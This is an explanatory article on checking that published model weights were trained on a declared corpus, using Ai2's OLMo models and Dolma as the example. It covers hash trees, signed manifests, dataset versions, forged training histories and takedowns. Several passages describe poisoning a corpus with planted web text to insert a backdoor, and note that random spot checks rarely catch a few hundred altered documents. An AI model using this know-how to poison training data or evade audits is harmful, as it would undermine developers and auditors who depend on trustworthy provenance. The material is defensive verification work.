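# Tying released model weights to published pretraining data: hashes, manifests, dataset poisoning and tests of training membership

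## What it takes to tie a model's weights to a published corpus

Training-data verification means checking a developer's claim that it trained a particular language model on a particular collection of text. Few developers publish enough for anyone to attempt this. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is an exception, publishing both the weights of its OLMo models and Dolma, the corpus on which it says it trained them. An outsider can download both but still has to check that the models were trained on that corpus. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists this among the field's unsolved problems, on the grounds that an auditor's finding that a dataset contains no harmful or copyrighted text is worth little if the developer trained on a different dataset.

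A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input text into predictions. One of the first OLMo models has seven billion of them. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a program runs text from the corpus through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens. The training program adjusts the weights once per batch, a group of text samples that it processes together, and from time to time it saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A content hash, such as SHA-256, is a short fixed-length value that a program computes from data. Changing any bit of the data changes the hash, so two people can compare hashes to check whether they have the same file.

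### Dolma and its versions

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an English corpus of three trillion tokens in more than four billion documents. The team began with about 200 terabytes of raw text and kept about 11. Most of the corpus comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Source | Kind of text | Documents (millions) | Tokens, Llama tokeniser (billions) | Tokens, GPT-NeoX tokeniser (billions) |
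|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | web pages | 3,734 | 2,479 | 2,180 |
| GitHub | code | 210 | 411 | 342 |
| Reddit | social media | 377 | 89 | 80 |
| Semantic Scholar | academic papers | 38.8 | 70 | 57 |
| Project Gutenberg | books | 0.056 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | encyclopedic | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Total | | 4,367 | 3,059 | 2,668 |

The last column comes from *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the first OLMo models. Both papers report the same number of bytes. Their token totals differ by almost 400 billion because they use different tokenisers, so a token count does not identify a corpus.

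The name of a corpus doesn't identify the exact data a model was trained on. The dataset card for Ai2's *Dolma* (2023) lists six versions from August 2023 to April 2024, two of them samples. Ai2 trained OLMo-1B on version 1.5, OLMo-7B on a sample of version 1.5 with roughly 1.9 trillion tokens, and a later 7B model on version 1.7. The 2024 paper describes version 1.6, but the card lists no model trained on that version. The next generation, OLMo 2, used only parts of Dolma. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), its pretraining mix took papers, mathematics and encyclopedia text from Dolma 1.7, web pages from another corpus, DCLM, and code from StarCoder.

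*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dolma 3 for the following generation of models. Dolma 3 comes as both a pool of about nine trillion tokens of cleaned source text and a mix of about six trillion tokens used in training, which may repeat parts of the pool. The card for Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* opens with a warning that anyone who wants the training data should use the mix instead. A claim that mentions only "Dolma" is too vague to check; it must specify a version and should preferably include hashes.

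### From web page to weights

To turn web pages into a released model, developers collect the pages as documents, filter the documents into corpus files, tokenise the files into arrays, and train the weights on ordered batches from those arrays. The first OLMo models are a convenient example because Ai2 documented most of these steps.

The first step is collecting the data. Common Crawl publishes periodic snapshots of the web, and Dolma draws on 25 of them from 2020 to 2023. A page's owner may change or delete it after the crawl, and then nobody can go back to the page to confirm what the crawler received. Someone may also alter a page before the crawl so that the snapshot includes the alteration.

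Filtering then turns collected documents into corpus files. For Dolma's web text, a language filter kept pages that scored at least 0.5 for English, which removed 61.7 per cent of the data by size. Together with deleting repeated paragraphs, this cut 175.1 terabytes to 27.7. Further rules removed text that looked like web page boilerplate, sentences that a classifier scored as toxic, and personal information. Each step has settings, and changing a threshold produces a different corpus under the same name. *ExclaveFL* (2024), a paper on verifiable claims in training across several organisations, gives an ordinary example in which a data provider accidentally omits or misconfigures a preprocessing step. Storage is another weak point. The repository of Ai2's *dolma* on the hosting site Hugging Face takes up 1.39 megabytes because it holds lists of download addresses rather than the text, so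 a hash of the repository would cover only the lists. To cover the text, a developer needs a manifest, a machine-readable list of the corpus files with their sizes and hashes.

At the tokenising step, Groeneveld and colleagues put an end marker after each document, joined all the documents, and cut the result into training instances of 2,048 tokens. An instance can therefore start in the middle of one document and end in the middle of another. If someone repeats this step with a slightly different tokeniser, or joins the files in a different order, the cuts fall in different places and the instances no longer match the originals, even though every document is intact.

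The training program then shuffled the instances and grouped them into batches of about 2,048, or roughly four million tokens each. Groeneveld and colleagues state that outsiders can reconstruct the order and exact content of each batch from the released files. A data-order manifest is any record that permits this. Without one, losing the random seed makes the order unrecoverable, and a run that crashes and resumes at the wrong position will repeat or skip batches even though the corpus is unchanged.

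The last thing to check is the training itself, where a developer has the most opportunities to take undeclared steps. The developer can start from weights that already contain earlier training, add extra batches, or continue training on other data afterwards. Later stages are often declared openly. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on the Dolma 3 mix, then on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" text, and then on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ai2 ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results. Because no single sequence of batches produces that model's released weights, a checker has to verify the merge as well.

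### Why the weights contain no readable record

In its simplest form, the adjustment after each batch is

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the batch)

where η is a small step size and the gradient gives the direction in which the prediction error rises fastest. OLMo uses a more elaborate rule, but the relevant feature is the same. The program averages over everything in the batch, adds the result to the weights and throws the text away. OLMo-7B went through more than half a million such steps on 2.46 trillion tokens, about 350 tokens for each weight. The text leaves statistical traces, and models can recite some passages, but no part of the file lists the documents that shaped it.

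Different data can also produce the same training step. Suppose a model with one weight *w* predicts *y* as *wx*, and its loss is half the squared error. The gradient is then *x*(*wx* − *y*). At *w* = 1, the examples (*x* = 1, *y* = 0) and (*x* = 2, *y* = 1.5) both give a gradient of 1. Someone who sees only the weight before and after the step can't tell which example the program used.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that this is also possible for standard models and datasets. They searched for substitute batches that give nearly the same update as the real ones, and concluded that even a complete sequence of checkpoints and batches cannot formally prove that some data was absent from training. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) restates a related theorem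 that, for some datasets, an entirely separate dataset can reproduce a training trajectory.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors that substitute batches leave with the small numerical differences that arise when someone honestly repeats a computation. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, which made them easy to detect. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds a theoretical reason to think forgery is difficult. In linear regression and one-layer networks, the set of data that could imitate an update to within a tolerance ε shrinks in proportion to ε. These results are reassuring for a checker who has the checkpoints and the batches, but they don't help one who has only the final weights, because there are then no updates to compare.

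A hash of the corpus and a hash of the weights don't show that the weights were trained on that corpus, because each hash identifies only the bytes it was computed from. A developer could publish the correct hash of every Dolma file, or a single hash-tree root that covers them all, next to the correct hash of a model trained on quite different text, and every hash would match.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements that list dataset hashes, code versions and hashed random seeds, along with the hash of the model file. With such a statement, a user can confirm who made the claim and which file it covers, so nobody can swap in another model unnoticed. But the signature doesn't prove that the model was trained on the listed datasets, because a developer can sign a false statement.

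The training computation links the two hashes, and an outsider could in principle repeat it. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole process for a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, including later fine-tuning, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, costing $2.75 million at two dollars per processor-hour. The new weights would still not match the released ones bit for bit, because computers round as they add and the order of addition varies from run to run. Similar benchmark scores can't substitute for a match, because separately trained models can score alike. Groeneveld and colleagues trained one 7B model on AMD processors and another on NVIDIA processors, and found nearly identical performance.

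### Three claims in one sentence

"We trained this model on Dolma" contains three claims that need separate evidence: that the listed data went into training (inclusion), that nothing else did (exclusivity), and that the data was used in the stated sequence (order). A run on all of Dolma plus an undeclared private collection satisfies inclusion but not exclusivity, which researchers call "data addition". If a run stops halfway through Dolma, exclusivity holds but inclusion fails, because the developer has declared data it never used. Researchers call this "data subtraction".

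A checker can test for inclusion by measuring whether the model predicts documents from the corpus better than comparable text that it never processed. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) formally defines a proof of training data and reports that a model fits a stretch of text unusually well just after training on it, an effect that then fades. With a series of checkpoints, the checker can use this effect as evidence of the order of the training data as well as of inclusion.

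Exclusivity is the hardest of the three to check because the undeclared text could be anything, so the checker does not know what to test for. Choi and colleagues simulated the problem with GPT-2, a small older model, by adding undeclared data to one segment of a training run. Their memorisation test showed no difference because it can only examine documents that the developer has declared. They did detect the addition by retraining the segment from the preceding checkpoint, even when the added data amounted to only 5 per cent of GitHub code. Retraining works only if the checker has the checkpoints and suitable hardware, and picks the right segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection.

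Sampling also works less well for exclusivity. If a random one per cent of the declared documents all show signs of use, the checker has good reason to believe that most of the rest were used too, but no sample of a record can give the same assurance about what the record leaves out. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes the simplest such omission, in which a developer trains a model first on a privately scraped dataset and then on the declared one. Every entry in the record of the second stage may be true, so to catch the omission a checker has to test whether the first weights in the record are random, as they should be at the start of training.

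### Error, deceit and outside tampering

A claim about training data can be false because the developer made a mistake or lied. It can also be true but misleading, if an outsider altered the data without the developer's knowledge. A check that works for one of these cases may be useless for another.

Good records help a lot in catching honest mistakes, such as citing the wrong version of the corpus, skipping a filter or resuming a run in the wrong place. The developer has no reason to hide these mistakes. An outsider can recompute the hashes, rebuild the batches from the published seed and settings, and report any mismatch.

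A dishonest developer also writes the training records, so their internal consistency is much weaker evidence. Choi and colleagues point out that the developer can fake a training history simply by declaring that training began from the finished weights. The checks then have to rely on something outside the developer's control, such as a hash published before training began, a segment of training that someone else repeats, or a statistical test on the weights. Choi and colleagues assume a developer who will lie only if detection is unlikely, so even an imperfect check may deter lying if it catches most large lies.

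A developer's records can be complete and accurate even when an outside attacker has poisoned the corpus. Suppose someone plants text on a web page before the crawl. The text enters the corpus, the corpus hash covers it, and a faithful replay of training reproduces the weights, because the model did train on it. All three claims hold, but the model may still contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. To find the planted text, a checker has to compare the collected document with an independent copy of the page or examine the text itself.

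If the attacker instead changes a file after the dataset's maker has published the file's hash, anyone who compares the two will notice. The developer has to make this comparison before training, on the copy that the training program will read. Later checks are a poor substitute, since Choi and colleagues concede that their tests cannot yet detect additions as small as those that can insert a backdoor.

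## Hashing a corpus: file digests and hash trees

Comparing a file with its published hash reveals tampering only if nobody can make a different file with the same hash. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies SHA-256, a common choice for datasets. The function turns an input of almost any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but with a line break after the word it begins 5891b5b5, although a reader would see the same text.

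### What SHA-256 guarantees

NIST's *Hash Functions* sets out three properties of an approved hash function. Collision resistance means nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Second-preimage resistance means nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same hash as a given input. Preimage resistance means nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a randomly chosen hash value.

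Second-preimage resistance protects a published corpus file from an outsider who wants to replace it, because the replacement has to match an existing hash. A dishonest developer has an easier task, because they can choose both files in advance, a clean one for auditors and another for training, and only need the two hashes to match. Preventing this requires collision resistance. NIST puts SHA-256's collision resistance at 128 bits, so finding a collision would take about 2^128 hash computations, or about 11 billion years at 10^21 computations a second. The second-preimage strength is 256 − L bits, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the input's length in 512-bit blocks. Hashing all 11 terabytes of Dolma as a single input would make L about 37, leaving 219 bits.

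These strengths assume that nobody finds a shortcut. SHA-256 processes each block in 64 steps, and cryptographers measure progress by how many steps they can attack. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) announced a collision that a computer can produce. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) described an attack on 37 steps, the first increase in the number of steps in 12 years. A few months later, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached 38 steps for SHA-256 with a complexity of 2^104.3, which is still far from feasible, and reported that the method fails for SHA-256 at 39. The full function remains unbroken, but a developer who wants a commitment to last for decades could, with little extra effort, publish a second hash from the separate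 SHA-3 family.

NIST is phasing out SHA-1, an older hash function for which collisions have become practical. It deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, and plans to remove it from its last remaining protocols by the end of 2030.

Short hashes are also risky because different documents can have the same hash by accident. Among Dolma's 4.37 billion documents, the chance that at least two different documents share a SHA-256 hash is about 1 in 10^58. With a 64-bit hash, the chance would be about 40 per cent.

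A matching SHA-256 hash therefore establishes that two files are identical, but not who wrote the text or whether it is accurate.

### Files, documents and tokens

Developers commonly distribute a corpus as compressed files with one record per line in JSON, a text format that stores named fields such as a document's identifier and its text. They can hash the corpus at several levels.

| What the developer hashes | Changes that alter the hash but not the text | What a match establishes |
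|---|---|---|
| Compressed file | A different compression setting; a new date in the file header | The download is identical to the published file |
| Decompressed file | Reordered JSON fields; extra spaces between fields | The records are identical and in the same order |
| Text of one document | A different encoding of an accented letter; different line endings | This document is identical, whichever file holds it |
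| Token array | A different tokeniser; storing each token in four bytes instead of two | A training program would read the same numbers |

The hash of the compressed file is the most convenient for checking a download, because the checker doesn't have to unpack anything. But it stops matching if someone recompresses the data. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes that whoever recompresses or unpacks a dataset should write a new manifest that points to the original's manifest. A checker can then repeat the conversion and confirm both hashes.

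Document hashes still match when a developer rearranges the same documents into different files. They also let a checker identify which documents changed, whereas a file hash only shows that something in the file did. Token-array hashes come closest to what the model processed, but they apply to only one tokeniser, and a reader needs that tokeniser to turn the tokens back into text. Stokes and colleagues also considered hashing each training batch, but developers often choose a batch size only after experimenting, so the dataset's maker would have to compute a separate set of hashes for every size someone might use.

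### Canonical forms

A canonical form is a set of rules that gives each document exactly one sequence of bytes. Without one, two people can hold the same document and compute different hashes. These two JSON records contain the same information:

`{"id": "17", "text": "café"}`

`{"text": "café", "id": "17"}`

Most programs treat two JSON records as equal if they differ only in field order or spacing, but their bytes differ, so their hashes differ too. The rules for writing records before hashing therefore have to fix the order of the fields and the spaces between them. They also have to fix how to write numbers, since 1 and 1.0 can mean the same thing, and whether to store "é" directly or as the escape code `\u00e9`.

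Even then, "café" has two common encodings. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, allows "é" as a single character, which takes the bytes C3 A9 in the usual UTF-8 encoding, or as a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, which takes 65 CC 81. Unicode normalisation converts text to one form or the other. NFC uses the single character where one exists, and NFD uses the separate accent. A third form, NFKC, also replaces characters that it treats as stylistic variants, so that "10²" becomes "102". This makes it unsuitable where the meaning of the text must stay the same.

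The rules must also specify the line endings and which fields to hash. If the hash covers only the text, someone can change a document's recorded source or licence without changing the hash.

Normalising text before hashing can hide differences that affect training. A tokeniser may split the two encodings of "café" into different tokens, so a model trained on one receives different input from a model trained on the other. If the developer hashes the normalised text but trains on the original, the hash is the same for both encodings. The developer can avoid this by saving the normalised text as the corpus and training on that. Otherwise the commitment should cover the original bytes, with a separate hash of the normalised text to help people find matching documents.

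### A hash tree over eight documents

A hash tree combines the hashes of many documents into a single hash, the root. Version-controlled repositories use a similar structure to identify each version of their files. Call the documents D1 to D8, write H for SHA-256, and let ‖ mean joining two pieces of data end to end. The developer builds the tree in four steps:

1. Hash each document with a zero byte in front: h1 = H(0 ‖ D1), and so on up to h8.
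2. Join neighbouring hashes with a one byte in front and hash them again: h12 = H(1 ‖ h1 ‖ h2), then h34, h56 and h78 in the same way.
3. Repeat with those four results: h1234 = H(1 ‖ h12 ‖ h34) and h5678 = H(1 ‖ h56 ‖ h78).
4. Compute the root = H(1 ‖ h1234 ‖ h5678).

The developer publishes the root and the number of documents. To prove later that D3 belongs to the corpus, the developer sends a checker D3, its position and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The checker computes h3 from D3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h34 with h12 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the published root, D3 is in the committed corpus at that position. The three hashes take up 96 bytes, and the checker doesn't need the other seven documents.

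Changing a comma in D3 changes h3, h34, h1234 and the root. To pass off a different document as D3, someone would have to find a collision for one of these four hashes.

Without the zero and one bytes, a cheat could join h1 and h2 into a 64-byte string, present it as a document, and prove its inclusion, because the string's hash would be h12. The document count matters because some tree designs repeat the last document when the number is odd, so a list of three documents can have the same root as a list of four in which the third appears twice.

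Doubling the corpus adds only one hash to a proof. For 2^32 documents, about 4.29 billion, a proof contains 32 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,024 bytes. Dolma's 4.37 billion documents slightly exceed 2^32, so some of its proofs would need a 33rd hash. The developer has to read the whole corpus once to build the tree. Storing every hash in a tree over 2^32 documents takes about 275 gigabytes, which is small compared with Dolma's 11 terabytes of text.

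### Proving that a document is absent

An author may want evidence that a particular text is not in the corpus. With the tree above, the developer would have to reveal the whole list of documents to show this. If the developer first sorts the documents by their hashes, revealing two entries is enough.

Suppose the eight sorted hashes begin 0b, 1f, 3a, 5c, 7e, 91, c4 and e8, and the author's text has a hash beginning 6d, which would fall between 5c and 7e. The developer gives inclusion proofs for those two entries, showing that they occupy positions 4 and 5. There is no position between them, so the text is absent. For 2^32 documents, the two proofs take at most 2,048 bytes, plus 64 for the neighbouring hashes. If the hash would come before the first entry or after the last, one proof is enough, provided the checker knows the number of documents.

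The proof works only if the list is in order. A dishonest developer could put the author's text in the wrong place and then "prove" its absence from the right one. To rule this out, someone has to read all the document hashes once, about 137 gigabytes for 2^32 documents. In another design, the sparse hash tree, each document's hash determines its position, and a checker doesn't count a document found anywhere else as included.

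An absence proof also covers only one exact sequence of bytes, so a copy of the author's text with an extra space could still be in the corpus. It does not cover text that the developer used in training but did not declare. Sorting also discards the original order of the documents, so a developer who wants to commit to that order needs a second tree.

Publishing document hashes can disclose private text, because preimage resistance doesn't protect text that someone can guess. There are only 10 billion ten-digit telephone numbers, for example, and an ordinary computer can hash them all and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to each document before hashing prevents this, but authors then need the developer's help to check whether the corpus includes their text.

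### What spot checks miss

A checker with a trusted manifest might save time by re-hashing a random sample of documents. If *k* of the *N* documents differ from the manifest, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one of them is approximately

1 − (1 − k/N)^n

If 250 documents in a corpus of 4 billion have been altered, a random sample of one million will contain 0.0625 of them on average, and the chance of finding at least one is about 6 per cent. This matters because a few hundred documents may be enough for a poisoning attack.

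The chance of detection rises with the number of altered documents. With 10,000 altered documents, the same sample finds at least one about 92 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 250 altered documents, the checker needs to sample about 48 million documents, or 1.2 per cent of the corpus. For the same chance of finding a single altered document, the checker needs to sample 95 per cent of the corpus. Spot checks therefore work well for detecting a wrong version or a missing filter, which affects many documents, but poorly for detecting a targeted change to a few.

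Comparing every document with the manifest finds all 250. At one gigabyte a second, a computer can hash 11 terabytes in about three hours. The checker should also look for documents that are in the corpus or the manifest but not both. Sampling makes more sense for slower checks, such as comparing documents with independent copies of the original web pages.

Two people who each hold a full tree can find where their copies of the corpus differ without exchanging them. They compare roots, then the two hashes below each mismatch, and continue down to the documents. For 250 changes among 2^32 documents, this takes at most about 16,000 hashes from each person, or roughly half a megabyte. The method works only if the documents have kept their positions, since inserting one near the start shifts every document after it.

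A full comparison still can't find documents that an attacker planted before the developer computed the hashes.

### Signatures and dates

A root published without a signature could come from anyone. The developer can sign it with a private key, and others can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact root. They also need a reason to believe that the key belongs to the developer. For this, Stokes and colleagues rely on certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for the owners of keys, as they do for secure websites.

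A signature doesn't reliably show when the developer committed to a corpus. Stokes and colleagues note that a signer can set the local clock to a false time. A developer could train on one corpus, then assemble a more presentable one and sign its root with a date from before training. To prevent this, the developer can send the root to a timestamp authority, an outside service that signs it together with the current time. Stokes and colleagues instead record manifests in a ledger that preserves the order of publication and issues receipts that let a user confirm an entry without querying the ledger.

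Either method shows that the root existed by a certain time. A developer could still timestamp several corpora and later reveal only the most convenient one. A public ledger makes this harder if the developer must enter every commitment under one identity. Deriving the random training seed from the dataset's hash also links the commitment more closely to a particular run.

### Signed manifests in practice

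The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops a standard for signed records of how people made and edited photographs, videos and other media. Under its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, software collects statements about a file into a claim, signs the claim, and packages the statements, claim and signature as a manifest. Validation includes checking the timestamp and whether the signer's credential has been revoked.

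C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies this standard to datasets, drawing on the proposal by Stokes and colleagues. Most dataset formats have no place for a manifest inside the file, so the developer stores it in a separate "sidecar" file. If a dataset has many files, the manifest can list their addresses and hashes. If the dataset is compressed, the manifest for the unpacked version names the compressed file as an "ingredient". A model's manifest can likewise name the dataset and the preceding checkpoint that the developer claims to have used.

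C2PA describes the list of addresses and hashes as simple and efficient, which is fair for a corpus of several thousand files. A list of individual documents would be unwieldy, since Dolma's document hashes alone would fill about 140 gigabytes. A developer could instead sign a list of files that gives each file's hash, its number of documents and the root of a hash tree over those documents. C2PA's own example has only three partitions, each containing one video. Lib.rs, an index of packages for the Rust programming language, lists a library that builds manifests of this kind for models, but the listing doesn't show whether developers use it widely.

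Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets, has broader support. Google Research's *Croissant* announced that three large dataset repositories, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML, would adopt it, and *Croissant* (2024) reports that supporting repositories hold hundreds of thousands of datasets. Each file's entry has a field for a SHA-256 hash, but MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) makes this field optional, so a dataset can have valid Croissant metadata without any hashes. MLCommons, the consortium behind the format, strongly recommends hashes for versioned datasets and advises against them for files that are still changing.

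A hash in an unsigned metadata file also offers little protection against someone who can edit both the metadata and the data. C2PA notes that an attacker can replace a checksum recorded in SPDX, a format for listing software components, along with the file itself. The publication date that Croissant requires has a similar weakness, because whoever writes the metadata supplies it.

Even the official examples contain mistakes. Several values labelled "sha256" in the Croissant specification have 32 hexadecimal digits, the length of a hash from MD5, an older function that is now broken. One has 40, the length of a SHA-1 hash, and another is just the word "sha256". C2PA's guidance gives the same hash for a model's structure, weights and training data, and labels one copy as SHA-1. These are presumably placeholders, but a program that copies them into a real manifest would produce entries that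 look complete but can't verify anything. Checking software should reject any value labelled SHA-256 that doesn't have 64 hexadecimal digits, rather than infer the function from the length and accept a weaker one.

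## Corpus versions, corrections and takedowns

A signed manifest describes a corpus as it was on a particular day. Developers later fix filters, add sources and delete documents that someone has objected to, so a claim about training data has to identify the state of the corpus at the time of training.

### What a pinned commit fixes

Git, the version-control program that most software developers use, gives each saved state, or commit, an identifier. It computes the identifier by hashing the list of files together with the author, the date and the previous commit's identifier. The file list is a hash tree, so changing any file changes the commit's identifier.

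Git handles very large files poorly because a full copy of a repository includes every past version of every file. Git LFS (Large File Storage) moves large files to a separate server and replaces each with a small text file called a pointer. Each pointer has three lines, which give the format, the file's SHA-256 hash and its size in bytes. The commit identifier is a hash that covers these pointers, so one short identifier can specify the exact contents of terabytes of text. However, Git still computes commit identifiers with SHA-1 by default, which is weaker than SHA-256. Git rejects files that show signs of the known collision attacks, but a cautious checker would also save the SHA-256 values from the pointers.

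Hugging Face stores each model and dataset as a Git repository. Users can request a "revision", which may be a commit identifier, a tag or a branch. The default branch, "main", is a movable label for the latest commit, so a script that loads "main" today may load different data next year without warning. The owner of a repository can also move a tag. Only the full commit identifier always refers to the same files. According to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B*, users load an intermediate checkpoint of the weights by a name such as "stage1-step10000". That name is a branch, so a checker should look up and record the commit behind it.

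A commit identifier doesn't guarantee that the files will remain available. Hugging Face lets owners collapse a branch's history into one commit and permanently delete large files. The old identifier then no longer retrieves the files, although anyone who kept the files and pointers can still check one against the other.

Hugging Face is replacing LFS with a system called Xet, which cuts files into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and stores each distinct chunk once. Xet chooses where to cut based on the file's bytes rather than at fixed intervals, so if a developer deletes a document near the start of an uncompressed file, only the chunks around the deletion change. Compression removes most of this advantage, because an early change usually alters the compressed bytes that follow it. The pointers still contain the SHA-256 hash of the whole file, so checkers can work as before.

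DVC (Data Version Control) and lakeFS do a similar job for data in other storage. DVC keeps a small file in Git with each data file's hash and path. Its default hash is MD5, which can catch accidental changes but can't hold a dishonest developer to a commitment. lakeFS adds branches and commits to cloud storage, and its commits record each object's location and checksum. If a team imports existing objects without copying them, anyone with write access to the underlying storage can overwrite an object without changing the commit.

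A pinned commit may cover little of a corpus, as in Dolma's repository. Soldaini and colleagues added the list of download addresses for version 1.7 on 16 April 2024, in commit 37f853d. Two later commits have moved "main" to 7f48140. Pinning 37f853d fixes the address list, the licence and a short loading program, but not the corpus text, because the repository has no LFS pointers to it. The loading program no longer runs with current versions of Hugging Face's *datasets* library, which dropped support for such programs in version 4.0.

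Ai2 put most of the Dolma 3 pool's text, its web pages and academic PDFs, in the pool's repository, so a pinned commit covers them. For the code, mathematics, arXiv papers and encyclopedia text, Ai2 links to four other repositories without specifying commits. Three of the four belong to other organisations. The linked sources account for about 2 per cent of the pool's tokens but just over 10 per cent of the training mix, because Ai2 left out much of the web text and repeated most of the smaller sources.

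### Which version trained which model

Dolma's contents differ substantially between versions. Oumi, which makes training software, lists RefinedWeb, arXiv and Stack Exchange among the sources of version 1.7, but none of these is among the six sources in the 2024 Dolma paper. To train the *OLMoE* model (2024), its developers combined DCLM's web text with the components of Dolma 1.7 that they considered high quality.

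| Model | Pretraining dataset | Amount used |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Dolma 1.5 | Full version |
| OLMo-7B | Dolma 1.5 sample | 2.46 trillion tokens |
| OLMo 1.7-7B | Dolma 1.7 | Main stage, then 50 billion tokens from a subset |
| OLMoE | DCLM web text and parts of Dolma 1.7 | About 5 trillion tokens |
| OLMo 2 1B and 7B | OLMo-mix-1124 | 4 trillion tokens, one pass |
| OLMo 2 13B | OLMo-mix-1124 | 5 trillion tokens, 1.2 passes |
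| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo-mix-1124 | 6 trillion tokens, 1.5 passes |
| Olmo 3 7B | dolma3_mix-6T-1025 | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Olmo 3 32B | dolma3_mix-5.5T-1125 | 5.50 trillion tokens |

Models in the same family can differ in their data. Ai2 trained OLMo 1.7-7B in two stages, and VentureBeat reported that the second stage left out Dolma's own web text and news but kept all of the Wikipedia text. *OLMo-Detect* records that the OLMo 2 models shared one mix but made different numbers of passes over it. The 13B model processed about a fifth of the mix twice, and the dataset's name doesn't identify which fifth.

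Ai2's pages are inconsistent about which mix Olmo 3 32B was trained on. The warning on the pool's card lists the 6T mix for both the 7B and 32B models, but Ai2's *Olmo 3 1125 32B* lists the 5.5T mix for the 32B model. Ettinger and colleagues planned the 32B run as one pass through 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped it at 5.5 trillion. The 5.5T mix is therefore probably the part of the 6T mix that the run reached, which a comparison of document hashes could confirm. The two models also differ in later stages, with midtraining and long-document mixes labelled October for the 7B model and November for the 32B model. The released 32B weights are a merge of four final checkpoints.

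A developer may also name a dataset before outsiders can download it. In an early version of the card for *Dolma 3 Mix (5.5T)*, Ai2 identified the 32B model trained on the dataset and noted that the full dataset was still to come.

Ettinger and colleagues describe the released mixes as reconstructions of the data that their program sampled during the runs, so the mixes are not the original training files either. They contain all the tokens used, and each document in them contributed at least one. A hash of a released mix therefore commits to a reconstruction that Ai2 assembled after training. A hash made before training could have covered only the pool and the sampling recipe, and a checker would need the sampling program, its settings and its random seed to get from the pool to the released mix.

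### Deletions after training

Privacy requests, copyright claims and the discovery of illegal material can all force a developer to delete documents that a model has already trained on. The deletion doesn't change the weights, so the public corpus no longer matches the one used to train the model.

Gao, Biderman and colleagues released the Pile, a text corpus of 825 gibibytes, in 2020. About 12 per cent of it was Books3, a collection of roughly 197,000 books from a pirate site. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pile, trained its GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia models on it. Gizmodo reported that the site hosting Books3 removed it in August 2023 at the request of the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. Others have since published versions of the Pile without Books3 and some other components. The hashes of the original training files can't be used to confirm that the remaining text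 in these versions is unchanged, because each original file mixed documents from all the Pile's components.

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion image addresses with captions, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected pointed to child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the non-profit that made the list, withdrew the whole list. In August 2024 it released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links (about one in 2.6 million) that matched records from child-protection organisations. Re-LAION-5B has about 5.5 billion entries, so those links account for very little of the difference between the two lists.

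Outsiders may also need evidence that a deletion took place. Business Insider reported in 2023 that Common Crawl had agreed to remove *New York Times* articles from its archive. In November 2025 Alex Reisner wrote in *The Atlantic* that the archive still contained articles publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove, and that none of its files appeared to have changed since 2016. Common Crawl's director told him that the file format was meant to be immutable. Common Crawl disputed the article's wider account of its work. Published hashes from before and after a removal would help settle such a dispute, since a file with the same hash can't have lost any articles.

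People can use a form to ask Ai2 to remove from Dolma any documents that contain their personal information. The dated notices on Dolma's dataset card mention the release of version 1.7 and a change of licence in April 2024, but no removals. The current licence lets others redistribute the corpus, so a deletion by Ai2 doesn't reach every copy. HCAI-Lab, a research group, keeps the source corpus for the Dolma 3 6T mix with a manifest for each document. The University of Washington's *olmo-mix-1124 Dataset* describes a copy of the OLMo 2 mix on one of the university's computing clusters. Copies like these could reveal later changes that Ai2 didn't announce. The university's copy isn't fully independent of Ai2, because two of its three sponsors, Noah Smith and Luke Zettlemoyer, also co-wrote the Olmo 3 paper.

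Deleting a document from the raw data and rerunning the filters may bring an older copy into the corpus. When Ettinger and colleagues found near-identical web pages, for example, they kept the most recent, so with that page gone, the filters may keep an older one instead. A developer should therefore delete the document from the finished corpus and check the raw data separately for other copies.

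### Keeping the hash of a deleted document

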